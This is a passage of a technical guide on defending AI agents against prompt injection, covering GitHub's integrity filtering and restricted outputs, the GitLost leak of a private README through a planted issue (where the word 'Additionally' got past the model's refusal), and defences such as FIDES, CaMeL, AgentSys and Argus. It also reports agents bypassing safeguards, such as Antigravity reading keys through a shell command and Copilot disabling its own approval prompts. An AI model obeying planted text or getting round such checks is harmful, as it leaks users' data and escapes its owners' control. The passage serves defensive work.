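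One argument for requiring a guarantee is that attackers choose their attempts. An average over test scenarios describes a random attack, but a real attacker looks for the scenario where the model is weakest. A planted instruction that works on one agent can also work on every similar agent until the developer responds, whereas an employee who falls for a fraudulent email is only one person. A parameterised database query is safe whatever the visitor types. No test result for a language model supports a similar claim, and OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

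The choice between these positions should depend on how much damage one successful attack can do. Suppose strangers make 1,000 attempts a year on an agent that fails 0.21 percent of the time, and about two succeed. If the agent can only add labels to issues, the maintainers have to correct about two labels. If a successful attack can reach the credentials that publish the project's software, as in Cline's case, even one is unacceptable, and the owner needs a rule outside the model that still holds when the model follows a planted instruction.

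## Filtering content by who wrote it

A rule outside the model can filter text by who wrote it, which an attacker can't change by rewording the text. The harness looks up the author of an issue and checks whether someone the owner trusts has endorsed it. If neither the author nor an endorsement qualifies the issue, the harness removes it before the model receives the text.

GitHub has built such a filter into Agentic Workflows, the product behind the triage agent. The product was released as a public preview on 11 June (GitHub, 2026). GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that searching for bad content wasn't enough, because attackers can reword it or split it across several fields. An attacker needs a trusted account or a trusted person's endorsement to get past a filter based on authorship.

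### Five levels of trust

GitHub gives every issue, comment, pull request and commit one of five integrity levels:

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Content from the project's owners, members and collaborators; pull requests from the repository's own branches; everything in a private repository; content from trusted bots and users |
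| Unapproved | Content from contributors, including first-time contributors |
| None | Everything else, including content from users with no connection to the project |
| Blocked | Content from users the owner has blocked |

The owner sets a minimum level for each workflow, and the agent sees only items at or above it. In a public repository the minimum is "approved" unless the owner chooses another. Private repositories have no minimum by default, so an agent there can read everything its access token allows.

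These defaults replaced automatic lockdown in the 17 March release, according to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) of 18 March. At first, the minimum did not apply to a workflow in a public repository if it signed in as a GitHub App, which gives software its own credentials. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) of 23 March announced the fix.

The right minimum depends on the task. GitHub recommends "approved" or "merged" for agents that change code and "unapproved" for triage. It suggests "none" for spam detection, as long as the agent makes no direct changes on GitHub.

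### How the gateway removes an item

The filter runs in the MCP gateway, a program that sits between the agent and GitHub's tools:

1. The agent calls a tool, for example to list open issues.
2. GitHub sends the results to the gateway.
3. A component called a guard labels each item, using the author's relationship to the project, whether a maintainer has merged the item and whether the repository is private.
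4. A reference monitor compares each label with the agent's minimum and drops the items that fall short.
5. The agent receives what is left, and the gateway logs each removal.

Only the guard contains logic specific to GitHub. The reference monitor just compares sets of tags, so GitHub could add another source, such as the project tracker Jira, by writing a new guard.

Each log entry records the tool, the item's author and the reason for the removal. An owner can start with a strict minimum, read the log and lower the minimum if the agent is missing something it needs. GitHub's *[integrity] DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report* (2026) counted 1,543 removals in 52 runs over seven days in March. About 95 percent happened on 19 March, two days after the new defaults came out, which may explain the spike. The report counts events, so an issue that an agent listed ten times could add ten to the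 total.

When the filter removes items, the agent gets a shorter list and no notice that anything is missing. In the week the defaults arrived, GitHub's triage agent tried three times to read a new issue and got empty results each time. It reported missing data instead of guessing a label. The filter may not have been the cause, but an agent would get the same empty results if the filter had removed the issue.

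Before the agent starts, a separate proxy filters the requests that a workflow's setup steps make to GitHub. It applies the minimum level but not the owner's list of blocked users, which the harness reads later. If an owner blocks a collaborator whose account has been stolen, a setup step could still fetch that account's comments. If a workflow pastes text into its task from the event that started it, that text seems to bypass both the gateway and the proxy, so the filter may not remove it.

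### Rules for reading and writing

The filter is a simplified form of decentralised information flow control, a security model that tracks both how secret data is and how far its origin is trusted. Every agent and every resource, such as a file or an issue, carries two sets of tags. The secrecy set *S* records which private sources the data came from, and the integrity set *I* records its level of trust. For an agent *A* and a resource *R*, GitHub Next gives these rules:

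- *A* may read *R* if *S*(*R*) ⊆ *S*(*A*) and *I*(*R*) ⊇ *I*(*A*).
- *A* may write to *R* if *S*(*R*) ⊇ *S*(*A*) and *I*(*R*) ⊆ *I*(*A*).

The levels fit these rules if each one includes the tags of the levels below it. An agent with a minimum of "approved" then has the integrity set {none, unapproved, approved}. A merged commit has all three tags and one more, so the agent may read it. A stranger's issue has only the "none" tag, so the gateway removes it.

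The integrity half of the write rule stops agents that read untrusted text from writing to trusted places. For example, an agent with a minimum of "none" has the set {none}, so it could not write to the default branch, whose set includes "merged".

The secrecy half prevents leaks. For example, an agent can read a private repository called payroll only if its own secrecy set includes the tag "payroll". An agent with that tag can't post a public comment, because the comment's secrecy set is empty and so lacks the tag. An agent without the tag can post publicly but can't read the repository, so no single agent can do both, whatever instructions it follows.

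### One issue at different levels

Maintainers can raise or lower an item's level with GitHub issue labels, the same kind as "bug" or "question". The owner chooses which labels count as approval and which as refusal. The next table shows what happens to a stranger's issue in a public repository.

| What happens | Level | Agent with minimum "approved" | Agent with minimum "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
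| The stranger opens the issue | None | Doesn't see it | Sees it |
| A maintainer adds the approval label "safe-for-agent" | Approved | Sees it | Sees it |
| Another adds the refusal label "needs-security-review" | None | Doesn't see it | Sees it |
| The refusal label comes off after a check | Approved | Sees it | Sees it |
| The owner blocks the author | Blocked | Doesn't see it | Doesn't see it |

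A refusal label overrides an approval label regardless of which was applied first, and a block overrides both. But a refusal label has no effect on an agent that accepts "none", so an owner who wants to hide an issue from every agent has to block its author. Neither a refusal label nor a block removes text that an agent has already read into its context window or saved to memory.

Maintainers can also endorse an issue or comment with a thumbs-up if the owner has turned that feature on. The gateway checks the level of the person who reacted, so a stranger can't endorse their own issue this way.

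### When the author is a poor guide

This filter helps the triage agent least, because that agent has to read strangers' reports. People who have only reported bugs normally have no formal connection to the project, so their issues start at "none". With the recommended minimum for triage, "unapproved", the agent would never see them. With a minimum of "none", it sees every attack from an account that nobody has blocked. A maintainer could approve each report first, but would then be doing much of the sorting. Systems that let an agent read untrusted text and then reduce the agent's permissions suit triage better.

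A maintainer may approve an issue without noticing instructions hidden in an HTML comment. The author can also edit the issue afterwards, and the approval label stays on it. Approval would be safer if it covered only the version the maintainer reviewed, as it does when a client pins a tool description.

Software can endorse an issue too. One of GitHub Next's sample configurations treats the label "triaged" as approval. If a triage agent can add that label, a stranger's issue could become visible to agents with stricter filters before any person has read it. GitHub's documentation describes a check on who added a reaction, but none on who added a label. The owner should therefore not let agents apply approval labels.

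GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter fails if someone steals a maintainer's account, since everything the thief posts counts as approved. Attackers do steal developer credentials, as the Gheist and Testmetest campaigns showed. An organisation can keep one list of blocked users for all its workflows, but the list helps only after someone notices the theft.

Merged text gets the highest level even if a stranger wrote it. That makes sense for code that a maintainer has reviewed, but the level applies to the whole pull request, which seems to include the description, and the reviewer may have only skimmed that. Trusted bots raise a similar problem when they repeat other people's words. For example, GitHub trusts Dependabot by default, and when Dependabot proposes updating a dependency, it quotes release notes that the dependency's developers wrote.

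In a private repository, the filter can hardly distinguish between authors because it treats everything there as approved. Some companies use software that turns customers' emails or error reports into issues in a private repository. If an attacker planted text in one of those emails, the filter would give it the same level as a note from the company's own staff, and raising the minimum level to "approved" would not remove it.

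### Restricted outputs

Integrity filtering limits what an agent can read, and restricted outputs, which GitHub calls safe outputs, limit what it can write. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), the agent has read-only access. To post a comment, it calls a tool that checks the request's format and saves the request to a file. After the agent finishes, a separate job with write permission checks the request against the owner's limits, cleans the text and posts the comment. The agent never holds the write credentials, so an attacker who takes control of it can't steal them.

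The owner lists the kinds of change the agent may request and limits the number of each. By default, the agent can comment only on the issue that started the run, even if it names a different one. The cleaning step removes suspicious links and text that looks like a password or key. Owners can also run a workflow in preview mode, which shows the proposed changes without making them.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists vetting all writes as one of the product's four security principles. But the specification acknowledges that an agent may still write something that looks legitimate but is inappropriate.

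GitHub also applies integrity levels to the memory that agents keep between runs. Each level has its own store, so an agent that reads strangers' issues can't leave notes for an agent that accepts only approved text. The name of each saved copy includes a short code computed from the filter's main settings, so the system can detect when the owner changes them.

### GitLost

In July 2026 the security company Noma published GitLost, an attack in which a public issue led a GitHub agent to reveal a file from a private repository. *GitLost*, by mcp.directory, examines the workflow files that Noma made public. According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), Noma used its own repositories, so no other organisation lost data.

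The workflow started when someone assigned an issue to a person or agent. It read the issue's title and body and could reply with a comment. The workflow file granted read-only permissions for the workflow's own repository, but the researchers had also given the agent a separate access token that could read their private repositories. Expert Insights names GitHub Copilot as the model, but the published file specifies Claude Opus 4.6.

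The attack had four steps:

1. Someone opened an issue in a public repository called poc. It looked like a note from a sales executive after a meeting and contained three requests. The first was to change the color of a login page, the second was for the contents of poc's README, and the third was for the same file in testlocal, a private repository.
2. The issue's assignment started the workflow. Noma credits an automation with assigning it, while mcp.directory reports that the researchers did so themselves.
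3. The agent treated all three requests as part of its task and used the token to read both READMEs.
4. The output job posted the agent's reply, with the private text, as a public comment.

The private README contained only a title and a short line, but the agent could have copied a longer file in the same way.

Noma says GitHub's guardrails blocked the attack until the researchers began the third request with "Additionally", after which the model stopped refusing. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes a reader's theory that the word made the request look like a continuation of the current task. The theory is plausible, but Noma gave no success rates with and without the word. mcp.directory says the word also defeated a separate job that scans outputs for threats, but Noma describes only a change in the model's behaviour.

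#### Whether the filter was on

The published evidence doesn't show whether integrity filtering was active in the test. The workflow's author had set no minimum, but the compiled workflow contained a guard with a placeholder for one, which the software would fill in at run time. Because poc was public, the default should have been "approved". mcp.directory lists the filter among the defences that were running, but the file it reproduces doesn't show which value replaced the placeholder.

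If the minimum was "approved", the agent's tools would have returned the issue only if its author was trusted, such as a researcher posting from the repository owner's account. In that case, the default filter might have stopped the same issue from a stranger. If the minimum was "none", or if the issue's text reached the model without passing through the gateway, a stranger could have carried out the attack.

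Noma's claim that an attacker needed no access is therefore unproven for a public repository with default settings. It is much more convincing for a workflow whose owner has lowered the minimum so that the agent can answer outsiders.

The filter could not have kept the private README from the agent in either case, because everything in a private repository counts as approved. Preventing the leak required the secrecy rule. An agent that could read testlocal would have carried testlocal's tag, and the write rule would have stopped it from posting a public comment. But as of June 2026, GitHub Next's article said that the system tracked secrecy without enforcing it, and that integrity filtering "cannot prevent leaks across repos".

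Noma's workflow file is consistent with that statement. Its rule for outputs accepted "\*", which mcp.directory took to mean that nothing checked a comment's content. GitHub's documentation for the gateway, *gh aw mcpg*, describes the rule as a list of the secrecy labels an agent may have when it writes. The asterisk therefore seems to have let the agent publicly post any private data it had read. The comment also met the other restrictions on outputs, because it went to the issue that had started the run and a README contains nothing that looks like a password.

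#### Who was responsible

SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* presented GitLost as a flaw in GitHub's product, while Expert Insights called the workflow misconfigured. Several developers also argued on Noma's test issue that the workflow was misconfigured. According to GitHub, a workflow can read other repositories if its owner gives it a personal access token that covers them, and the researchers had chosen to give it one. GitHub's documentation already advised owners to limit a token's access to as few repositories as possible.

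The critics are right about the token. mcp.directory replies that any demonstration has to set up the conditions it tests, and that some real organisations probably use one broad token for convenience. GitHub's defaults also did little to contain such a mistake, because the gateway lets the agent read every repository its token can reach unless the owner lists particular ones.

A Hacker News commenter quoted by mcp.directory proposed a stricter rule that treats the agent as working for whoever is talking to it and gives it no permissions that person lacks. Under that rule, an agent answering a stranger's issue could read only public repositories, which would have stopped GitLost without any need to judge the issue's text.

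The Next Web's *GitLost* reports that Noma proposed that GitHub's documentation include a warning about sharing keys between repositories, and that GitHub had not added one. GitHub did not respond to questions from the technology news site The Register. The flaw had no CVE when mcp.directory published its article.

#### What GitHub changed afterwards

Early coverage said that GitLost had no fix in code, but GitHub changed the relevant controls within about a week. The release notes up to GitHub's *v0.82.12* show the sequence:

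| Date in July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 8 | The software works out at run time whether an output's destination is public, and assumes that it is if the check fails |
| 9 | A gateway update brings support for this setting to all agentic workflow runs |
| 13 | The default policy for GitHub's command-line tool blocks access to private repositories from public ones |
| 13 | Owners can choose to allow flows from private to public repositories |

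The 8 July release changed an existing setting, so GitHub had begun some of this work before then. The notes for these releases don't mention GitLost, so it's unclear whether the disclosure prompted the changes.

GitHub's statement that it tracked secrecy but did not enforce it is therefore out of date, at least for data moving from private repositories to public places. A workflow like Noma's should now fail under the default settings when it tries either to read the private file or to post the reply.

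These restrictions are narrower than the full secrecy rule. They distinguish private from public, so they may not stop an agent from copying one private repository's data into another that more employees can read. An owner can also turn off both the limit on reading and the check on where outputs go with a single setting, described in GitHub's *feat* (2026), the record of the code change behind the new option. An owner who does this to fix a broken workflow would again depend on the model to refuse a request like the one in GitLost.

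## Keeping untrusted text away from decisions and secrets

When an agent has to read strangers' text and so can't filter it out, its owner can limit what the agent does after reading it, or split the agent so that the model choosing the actions never receives it. Both approaches are meant to keep working even when a model follows an instruction planted in the text.

### Two simple rules

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves never to give one agent all three. EchoLeak and GitLost depended on that combination.

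The rule protects only against data theft. An agent that can't send anything out can still delete files or add a flaw to the code it is writing.

Willison considers the route out the easiest of the three to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits network requests that could carry data to an attacker. It leaves planted text in place, so an answer may still be wrong. Such limits also need care, because Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes several that had gaps:

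| Product | Limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | The agent could connect only to listed domains | Anthropic's own domain was on the list, so the agent could upload files to an attacker's Anthropic account |
| Google Antigravity | The agent's browser could open only listed domains | The list included a site where anyone can record incoming requests |
| Claude's chat assistant | It could open only addresses from the user or from search results | It could also follow links on pages it had opened, and its choice of links could reveal private facts |

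Ayush Paul used the last gap to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it allows an agent at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrusted input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
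- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three without starting a fresh context window must not run on its own. A person, or another reliable check, has to approve its actions. Meta gives three examples of agents that manage with two:

| Agent | Keeps | How the owner restricts the third |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | A and B | A person confirms each booking or payment, and the agent can't visit addresses it has constructed |
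| Web research assistant | A and C | The browser runs in a sandbox with no saved logins and little private data |
| Internal coding agent | B and C | The harness filters everything the agent reads by author |

An agent can also switch properties partway through. For example, it could research a topic on the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

The issue triage agent has property A because it reads strangers' issues, and property C because it posts labels and comments. The GitLost workflow had all three properties because the researchers had given its agent a token for private repositories.

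Meta's diagram originally labelled each pair of properties "safe". In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) praised the rule but objected that an agent with only A and C can still do harm. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to the user's security, such as files in a sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

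If this reply is right, the rule depends on how well the owner knows which systems are sensitive. Cline's triage job could not push code, so an owner checking its permissions would have seen little sign of property B. But the triage job shared a build cache with the job that published Cline's software, and an owner could easily overlook that connection.

An agent limited to processing untrusted input and accessing sensitive systems or private data can also mislead the person who reads its answer, for instance by repeating a false account number from an invoice. Meta lists misinformation among the harms its Agents Rule of Two doesn't address. Starting a fresh session helps only if the harness carries over no memory or summary from the old one.

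### Labels that follow the context

The Rule of Two applies to a whole session. Running labels are more fine-grained because they track what the agent has read so far. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which every message and tool result carries two labels. One records whether its source is trusted, and the other records who may read it.

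The context window takes the most restrictive combination of the labels of its contents. It counts as trusted only if everything in it is trusted, and its permitted readers are the people who may read every item:

readers(context) = readers(item 1) ∩ readers(item 2) ∩ … ∩ readers(item *n*)

The harness checks two rules before each tool call. The agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only while its context is trusted. It may send data to someone only if that person is allowed to read it.

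Suppose Ana asks an agent to check the company's price list, read an email from a supplier called Dev, and send Dev a reply:

| Step | Context trusted? | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Start: Ana's request | Yes | Anyone |
| 1. The agent reads the price list, which Ana, Ben and Chloe may see | Yes | Ana, Ben, Chloe |
| 2. The agent reads Dev's email to Ana and Ben | No | Ana, Ben |
| 3. The agent tries to reply to Dev | The harness blocks the reply | Dev is not a permitted reader |

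The reply breaks both rules. Dev's email may be honest, but the harness blocks the reply anyway because the rules depend on the email's origin, not its content.

Neither label can become less restrictive during the session, so the agent gradually loses permissions over a long task. If the agent next opened Ana's private notes, it could send data only to Ana. It could no longer make payments, write to a colleague or change a shared calendar, even if nobody had attacked it.

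Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings, to measure how much the rules reduce task completion. With no attack under way, GPT-4o completed 93.3 percent of the Slack tasks without the rules and 20.0 percent with them.

The labels track only direct flows of data, so someone who can see which tools an agent calls might infer a secret from its choices. Costa and colleagues also treat tool descriptions as trusted, so a poisoned description would not change the context's label.

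### A second model with no tools

An owner can keep the context's label from changing by keeping untrusted text out of the context. Willison proposed the "dual LLM pattern", in which a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text, and another model, the planner, chooses the actions without seeing that text.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, combines this pattern with running labels and passes values by reference. When a tool returns something that would make the context's label more restrictive, the harness stores it as a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. If a user asks for a summary of three emails as a Slack message to a colleague, the task goes like this:

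1. The planner calls the email tool. The harness stores the emails and returns a name, such as `emails_0`.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise `emails_0`, and the harness stores the result as `summary_0`.
3. The planner calls the Slack tool with the colleague's name and `summary_0`.
4. The harness replaces `summary_0` with the actual summary and sends the message.

A planted instruction can change the summary but not the choice of tool or recipient. FIDES hides only the untrusted parts of a result, so the planner can still see trusted fields, such as a date that an outsider couldn't have altered.

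Sometimes the plan depends on the content of the untrusted text. For example, if the user wants a calendar event only when an email contains a meeting request, the planner must be told whether there is one. The harness can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. An attacker might change a no to a yes but can't fit an instruction into one bit. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the meeting's details, and the harness passes them to the calendar tool without showing them to the planner.

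The triage agent could work this way too. A quarantined model would read each issue separately and return one of the seven labels, so a planted instruction could mislabel only its own issue. The free-text comment would still be a problem because the quarantined model would have to write it.

#### FIDES results

In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, 152 planted instructions succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules turned off, and none against FIDES with the rules on. The next table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack.

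| Setting | Ordinary agent | Running labels alone | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The ordinary agent completed an average of 84 percent of tasks across the four settings, compared with 42 percent with labels alone and 50 percent with FIDES. Labels alone did well on travel because the rules allow many of the travel tools even in an untrusted context. FIDES did worse on travel because GPT-4o had trouble using variables. FIDES's travel score rose to 68 percent with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model.

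An owner should expect weaker protection than the benchmark result of zero successful attacks suggests. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field where the benchmark plants an attack, but an owner has to label data without knowing where attacks will appear. They also did not count attacks that altered some text without redirecting the agent or leaking data.

### Plans written before the text arrives

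Google DeepMind's CaMeL sets the whole plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. Willison welcomed it in April 2025 as an exception to more than two years of "alarmingly little progress" against prompt injection.

In CaMeL, one model turns the user's request into a program before any untrusted text arrives. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the program is written in a restricted form of Python, and CaMeL checks each tool call based on where its data came from. A quarantined model reads documents and extracts the values the program needs.

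If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the program reads the file, gets the amount and account number from the quarantined model, and passes them to the payment tool. Nothing in the file can add a line to the program. Because the account number came from the file, the policy can also hold the payment until the user confirms it.

#### Later tests and criticism

Other researchers have found that CaMeL blocks most attacks but reduces the number of tasks completed. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models, using an automated attacker that had six rounds to revise its text and learned only how often each version had worked. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, with at most 1.8 percent of attacks succeeding, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. When there was no attack, it completed 26.3 to 52.6 percent of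 tasks. PIGuard, a classifier, blocked every attack in a fixed set on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0 percent of the revised ones.

The benefit also depends on the model. *ATrust* (2026) tested CaMeL with Claude 3.5 Haiku, again on AgentDojo. On banking tasks, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 18.75 percent to zero, and task completion fell from 62.5 to 56.25 percent. On travel tasks, the attack success rate stayed at 0.71 percent with CaMeL, but completion fell from 55 to 5 percent.

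Some alternatives in *AutoDojo* reduce task completion less. Progent restricts an agent to tool calls that fit the user's request, and ROPE accepts a sensitive value only if it traces back to the user. Neither reduced completion by more than 7 percentage points, though revised attacks succeeded against Progent 7.7 percent of the time on GPT-4o-mini.

DRIFT, which uses a model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the task, reduced task completion by 18 points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5. Revising the attacks more than doubled their success rate against DRIFT on the three main models, to 9.0 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of the *AutoDojo* researchers also worked on ROPE and DRIFT, so its tests of those two defenses are not independent.

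*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of agents and information flow, reports weaknesses in CaMeL's defences and finds that some kinds of task require less strict rules. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises the choice of Python, whose loose data types and error handling make it hard to prove where information can flow. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to groups of cooperating agents.

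CaMeL is also hard to add to an existing product. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that its model has to produce structured plans instead of ordinary tool calls, so a developer must rebuild the software that coordinates the agent.

### Separate working memories

In an ordinary agent, planted text stays in the context and can influence every later step. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in undefended agents doing four-step tasks in AgentDojo. Planted instructions succeeded 60.5 percent of the time when they arrived in the first step, 15.4 percent in the second, 5.9 percent in the third and none of the time in the fourth.

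In AgentSys, the main agent starts a worker for each tool call. The worker calls the tool and reads the raw result in its own context window, and it may start other workers for smaller jobs. It can return only values in a format declared beforehand, such as a date and a price, and ordinary code checks that the values match the format. The harness then discards the rest of what the worker read. Another check examines any further tool calls that could change something.

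Isolation alone held the attack success rate to 2.19 percent. With all its checks, AgentSys had a rate of 0.78 percent on AgentDojo and 4.25 percent on a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench. When not under attack, it completed 64.36 percent of tasks, slightly more than the undefended agent's 63.54 percent. Wen and colleagues argue that a model makes better decisions with less clutter in its context, which may explain why their design avoids the usual drop in completed tasks.

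These are the developers' own figures, and *AutoDojo* did not include AgentSys among its ten defences. The protection also depends on the format of the returned values. An attacker can do little with a date, but a free-text field could carry a planted instruction into the main agent's context. FIDES would keep such text in a variable unless the planner requested its contents.

### What still gets through

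#### A wrong value in a permitted action

All these designs can protect the agent's choice of action while leaving the content of that action exposed. In the email example, a planted instruction could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the planner would send to the right person. An attacker could similarly change the time of a meeting or the account number on an invoice without making the agent call any tool the user hadn't asked for.

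The owner can require important values to come from trusted sources too. This stops the attack, but it also stops an agent from paying an invoice using the account number printed on it. A better rule for payments would compare that number with the supplier's details in the company's own records.

#### Instructions that really are in the document

Some users ask an agent to do whatever a document says. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves open:

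| Kind of task | Example |
|---|---|
| The user gives the action and all its details | Change my address to this one |
| The user gives the action, and a document supplies the details | Pay the bill in this file |
| A document supplies the action itself | Do all the tasks on my to-do list |

With no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5 percent of the time on the last kind, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 percent on the other two. An attacker can phrase a planted instruction as one more item on the list, so a filter for suspicious commands won't detect it.

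Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept attack success at or below 11 percent on all three kinds. For many of the to-do tasks, however, Progent and DRIFT permitted only tools that read data, which stopped the attacker from changing anything but also kept the agent from finishing the user's work. FIDES likewise failed many banking tasks because they required it to read a file and follow the instructions inside.

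In some kinds of work, the right sequence of actions often depends on what the agent reads. Costa and colleagues found this in about 43 percent of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, but only 5 percent of its office tasks. A model can't plan such a task without reading the document it depends on, so the agent's owner has to trust the document's author, limit the possible actions to a short list, or have a person check the plan.

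### Enforcement at the tool call and in the operating system

Rules about labels are only as reliable as the record of where text came from. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) examines instructions hidden in an image. The instructions are harmless until one of an agent's tools decodes the image into text. Another agent may then treat that text as ordinary output from the first agent.

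Their defence, decode-time provenance binding, labels the text as untrusted when the tool decodes it. The software between the agents and their tools signs each label with a key that the agents never hold. It also keeps its own record of what has entered each context, so a hijacked agent can't get approval by presenting a valid label from other text. Before a critical tool call, the software checks that record and blocks the call if untrusted text could have influenced it.

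In a small test with 24 attack texts, every attack on the undefended system leaked data. Two text scanners each let through 62.5 percent. The new defence let through none, but at first the agents could complete only 67 percent of legitimate tasks. An audited procedure for marking content as trusted raised this to 100 percent, but whoever runs that procedure becomes a target.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) also checks rules when an agent calls a tool. To test the rules, the researchers inserted the malicious tool call directly, as if the attacker already controlled the model. Otherwise, a model that resists planted text could make a weak rule look effective. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rules reduced task completion by 8.6 percentage points, even with simulated human approval for some blocked actions.

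#### Watching system calls

Kashyap and colleagues built Argus, a system that works in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program makes a system call when it needs the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Argus records the user's task, then compares the agent's system calls with it. It uses fixed checks for common cases and an analysis of meaning for those that the fixed checks can't resolve.

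When Argus finds a violation, it stops only the program responsible and reports the violation to the agent, so the agent can try another approach. It ends the session after too many violations. Rewording a planted instruction doesn't change the system calls needed to carry it out. Argus would still apply to an agent that turned off its own approval prompts, as Copilot did in 2025.

Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus with 126 attacks and 43 harmless tasks, using GLM-5.2, GPT-5.1 and two Claude models (Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6). Argus blocked 74.1 percent of attacks on average, ranging from 61.1 to 100 percent across models, and agents kept 96.8 to 98.4 percent of their usefulness. It reduces usefulness much less than CaMeL does but lets through about a quarter of attacks, so it works better as an extra layer of defense than as the only one. Kernel-level information about remote tools is also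 limited. For example, it can show a connection to an email service but may not show that the message is going to the wrong person.

### Credentials the agent never holds

An attacker can't use an agent to steal a password or access token that the agent can't read. GitHub's restricted outputs apply this principle to credentials that grant write access. OpenAI's Atlas browser offered a simpler version, a logged-out mode in which the agent acts without being logged in to the user's accounts.

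The owner of a credential has to keep it outside the whole environment in which an agent's commands run, because an agent that can't read it with one tool may read it with another. Google's Antigravity, for example, refused by default to open certain project files, including one where developers often store keys. In an attack that Willison describes, a poisoned web page led the agent to look for those keys. When its file-reading tools failed, it used a shell command to read the file.

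This prevents theft of the credential but not its misuse, because an agent that can send payment requests to a separate program can still request the wrong payment. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may grant access without establishing which actions its holder is authorised to take. The program that holds the credential should therefore also check the recipient, the amount and whose request the agent is acting on.

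When a coding agent does need keys, Willison recommends using accounts that have strict spending limits and no connection to live systems.

### Human approval

The Rule of Two and CaMeL both fall back on human approval when their rules would otherwise block a task. People judge these requests poorly when a harness asks them often. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

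Stronger evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding task and replace one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command only 13.6 percent of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, a pattern known as approval fatigue.

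Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in a favorable comparison because it was making the classifier the default, and people may take more care with their own projects than in a test environment, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts but notes that it would still have allowed 11 percent of the dangerous actions.

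Users also bypass the prompts. By June 2026, 43 percent of active command-line users had written rules that let programs such as Python run without a prompt, which in practice permits almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them, though many may just want a different plan. So an owner could ask for approval once, before an action that is hard to undo, and show where each important value came from. Unlike a request to run the payment tool, a prompt showing that an account number came from an outside email gives the user a reason to check it.

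## Auditing every source that feeds an agent

Owners can filter or isolate only the sources they know about, and few have a complete list. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 widely used harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, and confirmed an average of 23.5 text sources in each. Vendors often don't document these sources. In an audit, owners list every source and decide what to do about each one.

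### The procedure

1. Record the full text that the model receives in several real runs.
2. List every source that contributed to that text, and add any that the harness could load under other conditions.
3. For each source, note who can write to it, whether that person can also start a run, when the text enters, whether a reviewer sees the same text as the model, and whether anything stores it for later.
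4. Note which sinks the agent can reach after reading the text.
5. Decide whether to remove the source, filter it, isolate it from the sinks or accept it.
6. Repeat the audit when a tool, trigger or permission changes, and when the harness gets an update.

*AgentLens* (2026), which proposes a framework for auditing agents, notes that an agent's security boundary is still poorly defined. An audit that starts from the recorded text of what the model received avoids some of this difficulty, because all of that text is clearly in scope. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), a source-code audit of agent software, acknowledges that code alone is not enough, because an auditor needs some facts that only a running agent can supply.

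Li and colleagues made their recordings by adding code to each harness to log every request to the model. An owner who can't modify the harness may be able to route its requests through a logging proxy. The recordings will include any private data the agent has read, so they need the same protection as that data.

### What the harnesses load

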